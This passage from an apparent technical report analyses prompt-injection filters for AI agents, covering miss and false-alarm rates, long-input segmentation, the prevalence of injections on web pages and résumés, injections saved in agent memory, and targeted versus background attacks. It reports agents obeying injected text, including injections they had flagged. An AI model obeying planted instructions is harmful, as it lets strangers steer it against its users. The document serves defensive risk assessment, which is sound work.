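Lakera Guard's 22% is less impressive given that it also flagged 8% of the genuine reviews. With no filter, the warnings steered the agents' recommendations almost as often as the commands did (60% of the time, compared with 66%). Zendel and colleagues did not tune the warnings to get past either filter.

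A false warning gives the model no instructions to follow, so a vendor could fairly say it is not a prompt injection. But it can still let strangers steer the agent, which is what the operator bought the filter to prevent. Better training would probably not solve this, because a false warning can be worded exactly like a true one. Zendel and colleagues point out that review sites had this problem with fake reviews and turned to evidence outside the text, such as the timing of reviews and connections between accounts. A filter that scores each input separately has no such evidence.

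### Long inputs

Most of the text classifiers in Liu's study cut off long inputs, many of them after 512 tokens, or roughly 400 English words. They can't detect an injection in the part they cut off, even if they score well on a benchmark of short inputs.

Suppose a web page has 2,560 tokens and the filter processes the first 512, which is a fifth of the page. If the injection is equally likely to be anywhere on the page, and the filter misses 10% of the injections in the text it does process, the overall miss rate is

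80% + (20% × 10%) = 82%.

The alternative is to split the page into five segments, score each one, and use the highest score for the whole page. Meta recommends this for its Prompt Guard models. Sheltron's developers recommend overlapping segments, which make it less likely that a boundary cuts an injection in two. The filter now processes the entire page, but every segment is another chance of a false alarm. If the filter flags a harmless segment with probability p, and the segments are independent, the probability that it flags a harmless input with N segments is

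1 − (1 − p)^N.

Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, apply this formula to an input with 402 segments. With a false-positive rate of 1% per segment, the filter would flag a harmless input of that length 98% of the time. The table shows how quickly the problem grows.

| Segments | Input flagged if p = 1% | Input flagged if p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
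| 5 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 4.9% |
| 402 | 98.2% | 33.1% |

A filter should wrongly flag somewhat fewer real documents than the formula predicts, because segments of the same document resemble each other. If the filter reacts to a certain kind of table, its false alarms will be concentrated in the few documents full of such tables. It will still wrongly flag long documents more often than short ones, so a threshold chosen on short emails will be too low for long reports. To keep the false-positive rate at 1% for inputs of 20 segments, an operator would need a rate of about 0.05% per segment under the formula. That requires a higher threshold, which will also let more injections through.

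*LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of injections in long inputs, reports that for most filters, larger segments lowered the false-positive rate but raised the miss rate. Larger segments reduce the number of chances for a false alarm, but they probably also dilute the injection's effect on the score by surrounding it with more harmless text. No filter in the benchmark balanced the two errors well across segment sizes.

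### Where measurements are thin

**Hidden text.** Web pages can contain text that a visitor never sees but a program can read. Zendel and colleagues cite a crawl of 1.2 billion web addresses that found injections on 11,700 pages, about 70% of them hidden in the markup. BrowseSafe++ does not measure how well filters catch hidden injections in their original form, because Chen and colleagues required every injection to appear in the screenshot as well as the text. If one didn't, they moved it elsewhere on the page or discarded the pair. Hidden text is also a risk when the filter and the agent use different forms of a page, because a filter that checks the screenshot will miss hidden text that the agent reads in the HTML.

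**Images.** The screenshot results cover text that is visible on a rendered page. They may not apply to photographs, scanned letters or diagrams, where the text is harder to read and appears in different surroundings.

**Other languages.** In 24.4% of the page pairs in BrowseSafe++, the injection and the page have no language in common, and most of these are English injections on non-English pages. The main results combine all languages, so they do not show whether a filter misses more injections in Japanese than in English. English instructions stand out on a non-English page, so they may be easier to catch than instructions in the page's own language.

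**Source code and PDFs.** Liu's results for code come from answers to programming questions, and the READMEs are documentation, so neither shows how filters perform on the source files that a coding agent reads. The READMEs suggest that technical material can cause false alarms, since Liu excluded two further filters for flagging every harmless README passage. There seems to be no published miss rate for PDFs. A text filter would receive only the text that another program extracts from the PDF, so its result would also depend on that program.

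### Coding, computer use and browsing

Agent developers often publish results by surface, the setting in which the agent works. Anthropic did this in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the safety report released with the model in May 2026. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded when the model reasoned at length before acting.

| Surface | Attacks tested | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
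|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Single attempts by an automated attacker, 40 scenarios | 7.03 | 2.09 |
| Computer use | Single attempts by an automated attacker, 14 test cases | 7.14 | 5.11 |
| Browsing | Attacks by professional testers, 129 web environments, ten attempts each | 31.5 | 0.5 |

In the computer-use tests, the agent operates a graphical interface. The browsing figures count only injections that the model viewed, since an agent may never open the page that contains the attack. The card also reports that at least one of the ten attempts succeeded in 62.8% of web environments without safeguards and 3.9% with them. The 62.8% covers ten attempts, so it isn't directly comparable with the 7.03% for coding, which covers one.

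These rates measure how often attacks succeed against the whole agent, not how often its safeguards, which include probes, miss an injection. A model that can detect an injection may still follow it. Chen and colleagues tested fifteen models both as detectors and as agents on the same pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged that injection in the separate detection test.

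Safeguards cut the attack success rate to about 2% of its original level in browsing, 30% in coding and 72% in computer use. The type of content may partly explain these differences, but the attacks also differed. The browsing attacks were developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then reused on Opus 4.8. Anthropic cautions that they may miss weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8. The trade publication VentureBeat described them as coming from an attacker that adapted in real time, which overstates how hard this test was for the newer model.

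The choice of attacker can matter more than the surface. Claude Opus 4.6 showed a large apparent difference between surfaces, with an attack success rate of 0% in coding and 17.8% on a single attempt in a graphical interface, according to VentureBeat's report on its system card. For the Opus 4.8 tests, Anthropic and the security company Gray Swan trained a stronger attacker for coding because the existing one could no longer find successful attacks. The new attacker had a success rate of 2.34% against Opus 4.7 without safeguards, even though that model is newer than Opus 4.6.

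Safeguards also involve a trade-off between robustness and false positives. With them on, Opus 4.8 did worse in coding than Opus 4.7 (2.09% against 0.43%). Anthropic defends this as a better trade-off, but an outsider would need the false-positive rates to judge that.

Browsing results have since improved further. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded across 129 browser scenarios against Claude Opus 5, a later model, in Anthropic's own software. A team that builds its own agent on the model may not get the same protection. VentureBeat notes that the 0.5% for Opus 4.8 applies to Anthropic's browser extension and its Cowork product, and that customers who use the model through the API don't get those safeguards. The 31.5% is more relevant for their browser agents.

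## How does a small miss rate add up over many inputs?

The rates so far describe one input or one attempt. An agent that reads mail and web pages processes tens of thousands of inputs a year, and its operator needs to know how likely at least one of them is to compromise the agent, meaning to make it do what an attacker wants. That probability depends on both how many inputs contain an injection and how often the filter misses one.

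### From one input to many

If the filter blocks everything it flags, an injection succeeds with probability m × s, the miss rate times the share of missed injections that the agent obeys. An input contains an injection with probability q, the prevalence, so the risk per input is

r = q × m × s.

The agent gets through one input safely with probability 1 − r. If the inputs are independent, so that the result of one says nothing about the next, it gets through n inputs safely with probability (1 − r)^n. The probability of at least one compromise is therefore

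1 − (1 − r)^n.

Suppose that 1 input in 10,000 contains an injection, the filter misses 20% of injections, and the agent obeys 5% of those it misses. The risk of compromise per input is 0.0001 × 0.2 × 0.05, or one in a million. An agent that reads 50,000 inputs a year, about 137 a day, has a 4.9% risk of being compromised at least once that year. A company with 1,000 such agents reads 50 million inputs a year and should expect 50 compromises.

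The table shows how the risk grows when r is one in a million.

| Inputs read | Risk of at least one compromise |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 50,000 | 4.9% |
| 693,000 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 95% |

While the risk stays below about 10%, it grows almost in proportion to the number of inputs, so n × r is a good approximation. For small r, (1 − r)^n is very close to e^(−rn), which equals one half when rn is about 0.69. The chance of compromise therefore reaches 50% after about 0.69/r inputs. In the example, a single agent would take almost 14 years to read that many, and the company's 1,000 agents together would take five days.

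Halving any of the three factors halves r. An operator who can't find a filter that misses half as many injections could get the same reduction by using a model that follows injections half as often, or by letting the agent read half as much text written by strangers.

### Background and targeted exposure

The example describes background exposure, where an agent comes across injections that somebody left for any AI system that happens to read them. In a targeted attack, someone sends injections to a particular agent, and every one of them is an attempt. Prevalence then drops out of the formula, and the risk per attempt is m × s. With the same filter and the same agent, that is 20% × 5%, or 1%. The probability of success within k independent attempts is

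1 − (1 − ms)^k.

An attacker who sends 50 malicious emails has a 39.5% chance that at least one succeeds, and the chance reaches 50% at 69 emails. Five emails carry the same 4.9% risk as a year of background exposure, because a year's 50,000 inputs, at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, contain five injections on average.

Benchmarks usually report risk per attempt, while operators tend to count inputs, so it is easy to combine the wrong numbers and overestimate or underestimate the risk. Applying the 1% risk per attempt to all 50,000 inputs gives 500 expected compromises a year from one agent, when the right figure is one every 20 years. Applying the one-in-a-million risk per input to 50 malicious emails gives a risk of 0.005%, which is about 8,000 times too low.

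Most agents that accept outside email face both ordinary inputs and targeted attacks. The combined risk is one minus the product of the probabilities of getting through each safely. With 50,000 ordinary inputs and 50 targeted emails, the risk is 42.4%, nearly all of it from the emails. In this example, an operator who expects even a few dozen targeted attempts a year can mostly ignore the risk from ordinary inputs.

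The programmer Simon Willison argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is effectively worthless as security, because attackers look for the few that still work and need only one. But such a filter still greatly reduces the risk calculated with the formula if the attacker doesn't learn from failures. If the agent would obey 5% of all injections, including those the filter would catch, the chance that at least one of 50 malicious emails succeeds is 92% without the filter and 2.5% with it. The same filter would cut the yearly risk of a successful background injection from 22% to about 0.25%.

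But an attacker who can send 1,400 emails has an even chance of getting at least one injection past that filter, and one who learns which injections get through needs far fewer emails. Willison's argument is about attackers who learn this way, and for them a miss rate measured on published attacks is the wrong value of m.

Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and around 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts by an attacker who adapted. The formula gives 9.5% for 100 independent attempts at 0.1% each. Rounding alone may explain the difference, since a single-attempt rate of 0.06% would give 5.8%. A buyer who saw only the single-attempt figure would underestimate a persistent attacker's chances by a factor of at least 50.

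### How common injections are

A team can measure a filter's miss rate and how often a model follows injected instructions in a laboratory, but the prevalence of injections depends on what strangers write. If the team checks N inputs from its own traffic by hand and finds no injections, the true prevalence could still be as high as about 3/N at the 95% confidence level. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, the team would have to check about 30,000 inputs and find none.

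The best-known study of prompt injection on web pages is *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026), in which Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that adds 2 to 3 billion pages a month. The researchers searched for typical injection phrases, used Google's Gemini model to judge the purpose of each suspicious text, and then checked the results by hand. The phrase search alone would have been misleading, because most of the matches were research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection.

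The injections that remained were mostly pranks and attempts to promote a business or keep AI systems away from a site. A small number aimed to steal data or delete files, and these looked to Google like experiments by individual site owners. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the number of injections or their share of all pages, so the study shows that q is rising but not what it is.

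Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, do provide a value. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl for 3,963 known phrases and then validated the matches, partly by grouping similar ones and partly by inspecting them individually. Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real injections. They were on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. (This is the crawl that Zendel and colleagues cite. The larger total of 11,700 pages includes about 2,000 that the team found by searching two indexes of internet-connected machines for injections, so it can't be used to calculate prevalence.)

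Khodayari and colleagues call their result a lower bound. A search for known phrases misses injections in unusual wording, in images and often in other languages. Common Crawl also leaves out pages behind a login, and it could miss injections that a site shows only to AI agents.

For some agents, however, the figure is too high. In 5,408 cases, the site's owner had put the injection in the HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page, which an agent that receives only the page's text never reads. Injections were also rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites than on obscure ones, so an agent that mostly visits well-known sites would encounter fewer. Job listings and shopping sites, though, had higher rates even among popular sites.

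Prompt injection is much more common where the writer expects an AI system to read the text and has something to gain, as with résumés. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 real résumés from the recruitment-software company hireEZ. Its detector looked for text that a program can extract but a person can't see, then used a language model to judge whether the hidden text was an attempt at manipulation. It flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%.

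More than 90% of these contained only hidden keywords, such as extra skills, and no instructions. Applicants used this trick before language models, presumably to match keyword searches, and 0.6–0.8% of résumés contained hidden text between 2019 and 2023. If only explicit instructions count, the prevalence is about 1 in 1,400, which is still almost 90 times the rate for web pages.

The true figure could be slightly lower than the 1% that Zhang and colleagues describe as a conservative lower bound, or several times higher. Their manual checks suggest that about 14% of the flagged résumés were false alarms, which would lower the figure to roughly 0.9%. They also checked 100 of the résumés that two detectors had passed and found no hidden text, but by the 3/N rule, up to 3% of those résumés could still contain some.

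The same study shows why an operator should track the number of injections as well as their share. In one of the two datasets, the share of manipulated résumés fell from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to 1.0% in late 2025, but their estimated number per month rose because total applications grew faster than the share fell.

The table shows what these differences do to an agent that reads 50,000 inputs a year, with the risk per injection kept at 1%.

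| Prevalence | Where the figure comes from | Injections per year | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 124,000 | Web pages | 0.4 | 0.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | The example above | 5 | 4.9% |
| 1 in 1,400 | Résumés with hidden instructions | 36 | 30% |
| 1 in 100 | Résumés with any hidden text | 500 | 99% |

The last row assumes that hidden keywords affect an agent as often as instructions do, which nobody has shown. Even without that row, the yearly risk varies by a factor of 75 for the same filter and model. None of these studies covers private email, chats or internal documents, which are what an office assistant mostly reads, so any single yearly risk quoted for such an assistant depends on a guess at q.

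### What real injections ask for, and how often models obey

Few of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found could do serious harm. Of the 15,387 injections from all their sources, 157 tried to get the model to produce destructive commands and 13 tried to extract secrets, together about 1%. The largest group, with 8,469, asked for useless output such as random numbers. An operator who worries only about stolen data or damaged systems could therefore use a much lower q for web pages, but would also need a value of s measured on such attacks, since models may obey them less often than requests for useless output.

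Khodayari and colleagues also gave 13 models web pages containing 100 different real injections and asked for a summary. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs when the page was plain text and in 1.1% when it was HTML. Small models did worst, at 8% on plain text, while closed commercial models followed 0.6% of injections across all formats.

These figures are only a rough guide to s. The HTML result looks better than it should because the page was too long for some models and about a fifth of the runs failed. The test also had no filter, so it covered all injections, not just those a filter would miss. And a model that only writes a summary has no tools to carry out an instruction. Still, 5% is probably too high a value of s for a strong model facing ordinary web injections. With s at 0.6%, the yearly risk in the first example would fall from 4.9% to 0.6%.

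A targeted attack may have a much higher s. *InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) developed an injection using full access to the 7-billion-parameter model that the agent ran on. When the injection was in its context, the agent produced the attacker's chosen output 77% of the time. At that rate, if a filter missed 20% of attempts, each attempt would have a 15% chance of success, and the attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

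### Injections that the agent saves

The formula counts each injection once, but an agent may read the same one many times. Many agents keep notes about the user, project instruction files, or records of earlier conversations. Anthropic warns that an injection in any of these places "is reloaded each time the agent starts". A single miss can therefore give the attacker a new attempt in every session.

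Suppose an agent saves a missed injection and reads it 20 times in all, with a 5% chance of obeying it each time. If the readings are independent, the agent obeys at least once with probability 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If the agent in the first example saves one in ten of the injections its filter misses and reads each of those 20 times, the average s rises from 5% to about 11%, and the yearly risk roughly doubles, from 4.9% to 10.3%. Readings of the same text are unlikely to be fully independent, because a model that ignored an instruction once will often ignore it again. But the user's request and the rest of the context change between sessions, so the model may still obey an instruction it ignored before.

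Running the filter again whenever the agent retrieves something from memory helps only if the second check differs from the first, because a text classifier gives the same score to the same text every time. Tian and colleagues tested how well filters work at retrieval. They placed one malicious record in an agent's memory, added harmless conversations on other topics, and asked the agent questions related to the record. Each filter screened every retrieved page of memory before it entered the model's context.

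The table gives their results in percent. A perplexity filter blocks text that a small language model finds unusually hard to predict.

| Filter at retrieval | Questions where the record reached the model | Questions where the attack succeeded | Harmless pages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5 | 35.6 | 0 |
| ProtectAI | 39.1 | 29.8 | 0 |
| Judge (Qwen2.5-0.5B) | 36.2 | 27.3 | 0.65 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 35.2 | 26.7 | 0 |
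| Perplexity | 0 | 0 | 71.8 |

The first three filters cut the attack's success by only 16–25%. Even with Prompt Guard 2, ten questions on the topic would produce between two and three hijacked answers on average, all from one saved record. The perplexity filter stopped the attack completely, but it also removed 72% of the agent's harmless memories, which would leave the memory of little use. At their default threshold of 0.5, the first three filters blocked almost no harmless pages, so an operator could probably lower the threshold to catch more attacks without blocking too many harmless pages, though Tian and colleagues did not report results for a lower threshold.

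This was a hard test, since the attack had been tailored to the agent's model and the judge was a very small one. The results are therefore weak evidence of how filters would handle an ordinary web injection that an agent happened to save. But they do show that a malicious record can stay active over many questions. The record reached the model for about 61% of the first related questions and for about 35% over the first fifty, as new conversations displaced it. Tian and colleagues note that if a compromised tool delivered the injection, the record stays in memory even after someone has fixed the tool.

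Injections can also persist outside the agent. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the infected web pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection. An agent that checks such a page every morning would read an injection 365 times a year. The operator would log 365 inputs, although the filter had checked only one or a few different texts.

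### What the formula assumes

The formula uses the same r for every input. An average r works even if the risk varies between inputs, because when the individual risks are small, the total depends only on their sum, which the average preserves. But multiplying averages from different sources to estimate r can give the wrong value. If a filter misses 20% of injections in a benchmark but 80% in the documents where injections actually arrive, r is four times as high and the yearly risk is 18% instead of 4.9%.

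Résumés have the highest known prevalence of injections, and a popular filter missed almost all of them in one test. Zhang and colleagues ran Meta's Prompt Guard on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text, and it caught five of those 100. The injections were mostly keywords, which Prompt Guard was not designed to detect.

If the number of malicious web pages keeps growing as it did in Google's study, q will be about three times as high after a year. The miss rate will also rise if attackers learn what the filter catches. In either case, a risk calculated from last year's rates will be too low.

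Whether inputs are independent affects how compromises are distributed, but not their expected number. An average of 50 a year across 1,000 agents could mean a steady series of separate incidents, or one incident every 20 years that hits every agent at once. In the second case, the chance of any compromise in a given year is far lower than the formula gives, but each incident does far more damage. Real injections come in batches. The injections Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl came from only 285 sites, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of all the injections in their study.

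The formula assumes that the attacker needs only one success, which is reasonable when a single obeyed instruction can leak a mailbox. Some attacks need more. If the attacker in the earlier example needed at least two of the 50 emails to succeed, the probability would fall from 39.5% to 8.9%. The formula also treats ten compromises the same as one. When each compromise does separate damage, such as a fraudulent payment, the expected number of compromises is more useful than the probability of at least one. An operator can multiply that number by the average loss to decide how much a better filter is worth.

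## How do false alarms add up?

Nearly everything an agent reads is harmless, so a filter that rarely flags harmless text can still raise far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a filter catches 82% of injections and flags 1% of harmless inputs, as Horizon-Labs did on AgentDojo in Liu's study. If 1 input in 10,000 contains an injection, a million inputs include 100 injections. The filter flags 82 of them, along with about 10,000 harmless inputs, which is about 122 false alarms for each injection it catches.

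### Why most alarms are false

The share of alarms that are true is called precision. With a detection rate d, a false-positive rate f and a prevalence q,

precision = q × d / (q × d + (1 − q) × f).

The table applies this to a million inputs and the same filter.

| Prevalence | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 124,000 (web pages) | 7 | 10,000 | 0.07% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 82 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
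| 1 in 1,400 (résumés with hidden instructions) | 587 | 9,993 | 5.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 8,220 | 9,900 | 45% |
| 1 in 2 | 411,000 | 5,000 | 98.8% |

The number of false alarms barely changes across the first four rows, because it depends almost entirely on how much harmless text the agent reads. The last row is a balanced test set, where half of the examples are attacks. A developer would measure 98.8% precision on such a set, even though more than 99% of the same filter's alarms are false at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000. Accuracy is even less informative, because at that prevalence the filter is right about 99.0% of the time, while a filter that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time.

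Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, found this problem in a related kind of detector, which examines the record of an agent's tool calls instead of single inputs. In the published evaluations they reviewed, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. One of their own detectors had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions contained a successful attack, it would raise 12.2 false alarms for every true one. Its precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% depending only on the share of hard negatives, which are harmless examples that resemble attacks.

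For half of the alarms to be real at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the false-positive rate would have to fall to q × d, or about one harmless input in 12,000. Such a low rate is hard to measure, because by the 3/N rule a team would need to run the filter on about 36,500 harmless inputs without a single flag. Liu's two agent benchmarks contain only 1,872 clean outputs. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of them, but its true false-positive rate on similar outputs could still be as high as 0.16%. At that rate, even if it caught 61% of injections, it would raise about 26 false alarms for each true one.

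### False alarms within a task

Users notice failed tasks more than flagged inputs. Liu counts a task as blocked if the filter flags any of the task's harmless outputs, since one flag is enough to stop the agent or deprive it of data. The replayed AgentDojo tasks have 3.5 outputs on average and the τ-bench tasks have 2.3.

If false alarms were independent and every task had the average number of outputs, the cumulative formula from the previous section would give the share of blocked tasks. The table compares this prediction with Liu's counts at each filter's default threshold, all in percent. (PIGuard's rate is higher than the 20.0% given earlier because these are the outputs from the replay without any attacks, not the harmless ones in the attack test.)

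| Benchmark | Filter | Outputs flagged | Tasks blocked | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | PIGuard | 29.5 | 59.8 | 71 |
| AgentDojo | ProtectAI v2 | 30.1 | 69.1 | 71 |
| AgentDojo | Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9 | 53.6 | 74 |
| τ-bench | ProtectAI v2 | 66.9 | 80.3 | 92 |
| τ-bench | Horizon-Labs | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The prediction is too high for the filters that flag a lot, partly because false alarms cluster by task. A task may call the same tool several times and get similar records back, so a filter that flags one record will often flag the others. The extra flags then fall on a task that the filter has already blocked.

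Unequal task lengths also widen the gap. Each additional output raises the chance of a false alarm by less than the one before, so the filter blocks fewer tasks when lengths vary than when every task has the average length. Suppose half of the tasks have one output and half have six, which still averages 3.5. With independent false alarms at PIGuard's rate, the filter would block 29.5% of the short tasks and 87.7% of the long ones, or 58.6% overall. That is close to the observed 59.8%, so the gap alone doesn't prove that PIGuard's false alarms cluster.

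Comparing filters on the same tasks gives better evidence. Prompt Guard 1 flagged slightly more AgentDojo outputs than ProtectAI v2, but it blocked 52 of the 97 tasks, while ProtectAI v2 blocked 67. Task length can't explain the difference, since both filters ran on the same tasks, though some of it could be chance with so few tasks. Even so, an operator can't work out the number of failed tasks from the false-positive rate alone.

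Longer tasks need filters with much lower false-positive rates. Suppose a filter has a 1% chance of flagging each harmless page, independently of the others. An agent that reads 200 such pages for a research question has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. Keeping that chance to 5% would require a filter that flags only about one harmless page in 3,900.

### What each response to a flag costs

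Stopping the task disrupts the user more than any other response to a false alarm. An application that did this with PIGuard at its default threshold would abandon 58 of Liu's 97 AgentDojo tasks even with no attacker.

Dropping a flagged input and carrying on can make the agent fail the user's task, even when the alarm is true. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested defences on AgentDojo in *PIPETTE*, using the small agent model Qwen3-4B. Under an attack that imitates chat formatting, Meta's Prompt Guard cut the attack success rate from 46.19% to 0.24%, but the agent completed only 16.19% of the users' tasks, compared with 31.90% without a filter.

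The loss under attack came from correct detections, because the application discarded the whole tool output, including the data the user had asked for. False alarms didn't cause it, since the agent completed 63.92% of its tasks with Prompt Guard and 61.86% without it when there was no attack. An agent that He and colleagues had trained to ignore injections and still use the surrounding data completed 58.10% of tasks under the same attack. Dropping inputs also gives attackers a new way to interfere, because someone who can comment on a web page could include an obvious injection to make the filter hide the page from the agent.

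PIGuard did little harm to clean tasks in the same study. With the filter, completion rose by about two percentage points for Qwen3-4B and fell by about five for Llama-3.1-8B. This seems to conflict with Liu's finding that PIGuard blocks 59.8% of tasks. The two studies may have run the filter differently, but an agent can also finish many tasks without the output that the filter removes. For example, it can still pay a bill after losing the message that confirms a password change. Liu's figures therefore apply to an application that stops at the first flag, and are an upper limit on the share of tasks lost by one that drops the flagged input and continues.

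An application can instead ask a person, who can approve a harmless input and save the task, but this takes the reviewer's time. The company in the previous section has 1,000 agents that read 50 million inputs a year. At a 1% false-positive rate, its reviewers would receive about 1,370 false alarms and 11 true ones a day. At one minute per alarm, that is 23 hours of work a day. The reviewers would also get used to approving inputs, as Anthropic's users did with permission prompts. If they wrongly approved half of the real injections that the filter flagged, the effective detection rate would fall from 82% to 41%.

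A second check by a language model is usually the least burdensome response to an alarm, but the checks can still add up. Kale and Vishwanath calculated that standard probes would require 88 hours of checking per million tool outputs. Matched negatives reduced this to 74,000 checks, or 21 hours, and the probes still caught 99% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. Only 10,000 of the million outputs contained an attack, so most of the checks were still on harmless text.

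Those totals come from AgentDojo's ordinary outputs, and real traffic probably contains more instructions meant for people. Kale and Vishwanath projected the number of checks for different amounts of such text, using the rate at which each probe flagged harmless instructions in their tests. The table gives checks per million outputs at the default threshold, in applications seen during training.

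| Normal outputs with a harmless instruction | Standard probe | Probe with matched negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 315,000 | 74,000 |
| 10% | 374,000 | 102,000 |
| 25% | 463,000 | 139,000 |
| 50% | 611,000 | 191,000 |

An operator who plans for the first row but deploys the agent in a busy mailbox could therefore need about twice as much checking as expected. The projection also assumes that the second check catches every attack it receives. Injections that the filter doesn't flag never reach the second check, so it can't catch them.

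### Why costly alarms raise the miss rate

The value of acting on an alarm depends on the filter's precision, the chance that the agent would have obeyed the injection, and the damage that would have followed. In the first example, 0.8% of alarms are real. If the agent would obey 5% of the injections behind them, about one alarm in 2,450 prevents a compromise. If a compromise costs $10,000 on average, handling an alarm is worthwhile only if it costs less than about $4.

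A second of computing costs well under that limit, but several minutes of an employee's time may cost more. At a prevalence of 1 in 100, the limit rises to about $227, and almost any response is worth its cost. These limits are averages over all alarms. Inputs that score just above the threshold are usually less likely to contain an injection than those with the highest scores, so an operator will stop investigating them first.

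The operator lowers the false-positive rate by raising the threshold. If the company's reviewers can handle only 100 alarms a day from 137,000 inputs, the rate has to be about 0.07% or lower. Liu's results on AgentDojo show how many attacks a filter can miss even when the limit is 1%. All figures are percentages.

| Filter | False positives, default | Injections missed, default | Injections missed at 1% false positives |
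|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 20.0 | 41.4 | 99.5 |
| PIGuard | 20.0 | 26.9 | 97.9 |
| Judge (Llama-3.1-8B) | 11.8 | 13.0 | 44.7 |
| Judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | 6.7 | 22.5 | 42.6 |

The Llama judge looks like the safest choice at its default threshold, where it misses only 13% of injections. When the threshold is raised to limit false positives to 1%, it misses more than three times as many. For an agent that reads 50,000 inputs a year, where 1 in 10,000 contains an injection and the agent obeys 5% of those the judge misses, this change raises the yearly risk of compromise from 3.2% to 10.6%. A miss rate therefore underestimates the risk if it was measured at a threshold that produces too many false alarms for the operator to use.

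Operators can also miscalculate the threshold by calibrating it on too few examples. *PVDetector* (2026), which proposes a detector for agents with a narrow purpose, sets thresholds to flag at most 1% of 100 harmless queries, or one query. The true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 5%, which would give the operator almost five times as many false alarms as planned. Raising the threshold again to stop them would increase the miss rate further.

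### Over-defence

Over-defence is a filter's tendency to flag harmless text. The best-known test for it is NotInject, which *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced together with a filter. NotInject's developers listed words that were much more common in a collection of injections than in a collection of ordinary prompts. They removed words that didn't belong, then used language models to write harmless prompts containing the rest. Every flag on NotInject is therefore a false alarm, and probably a sign that the filter reacts to single words.

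More recent filters vary on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports results for several general safety filters, grouped by the number of trigger words in each prompt. Granite wrongly flagged 1.77% of prompts with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three, while LLaDA-Guard flagged none in any group. A filter that never flags anything would also get a perfect score, so NotInject results have to be read together with a detection rate.

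In PromptShield, a 2025 benchmark, Jacob and colleagues argue for comparing detection rates at a low false-positive rate, according to Liu. This accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms. Liu also uses this measure, but it is not yet standard. Of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues reviewed, only one reported detection at a fixed low false-positive rate.

NotInject is still useful because, as *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) points out, a detector tested only on attacks and ordinary text may look strong while blocking realistic harmless prompts. But NotInject is a poor guide to false alarms inside an agent. Liu found that InjecGuard, the filter released with NotInject, gives exactly the same scores as PIGuard, so it is the same filter that blocked 59.8% of AgentDojo's tasks. The main trigger seems to have been the format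 of the outputs, which NotInject's prompts with suspicious words can't test.

Liu's replay of clean tool calls is a better test for this purpose, and several newer filters do very well on it. At its default threshold, Horizon-Labs blocked none of the AgentDojo tasks and 1.6% of the τ-bench tasks. Wolf Defender and the larger Prompt Guard 2 blocked 3.1% and 2.1% of the AgentDojo tasks, respectively, and none of the τ-bench tasks. Only some filters therefore have high false-positive rates on tool outputs, and a buyer can avoid them.

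These low false-positive rates can't be paired with the detection rates quoted earlier, which Liu measured at thresholds that allowed 1% false positives. Horizon-Labs flagged none of AgentDojo's clean outputs at its default threshold, so that threshold is probably stricter and catches fewer injections. The clean outputs are also mostly records, which are easier to classify than much of what an agent reads. On Liu's sample of emails, web pages and READMEs, Horizon-Labs flagged 1.1% and Wolf Defender 3.1%. An agent that reads a hundred such passages a day would still get about one false alarm from Horizon-Labs or three from Wolf Defender.

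## What changes when attempts are correlated?

If attempts are independent, an attacker's chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Real attempts are often correlated, meaning they tend to succeed or fail together, because attackers reuse text and some agents are easier to fool than others. Correlation changes the chance of at least one success.

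### One injection in 100 documents

Suppose an attacker copies one injection into 100 documents, and the filter misses 20% of injections. If its errors are independent, it will miss about 20 copies, and the chance that it catches all 100 is 0.8^100, or about one in five billion. If its errors are perfectly correlated, there is an 80% chance that it catches every copy and a 20% chance that it misses them all. The expected number of misses is 20 in both cases.

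Perfect correlation helps the defender if the attacker needs only one copy to pass, because it cuts the attacker's chance of success from near certainty to 20%. But if the attack needs many copies to pass, for example to outnumber a product's honest reviews, correlation helps the attacker. The chance that at least half of the copies pass rises from practically zero with independent errors to 20% with perfectly correlated ones.

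When someone sends the same email to 100 people, a text classifier's results are almost perfectly correlated, because it gives identical text the same score. Results for copies inside different documents are less correlated, because the surrounding text also affects the score. The agent's response adds more variation.

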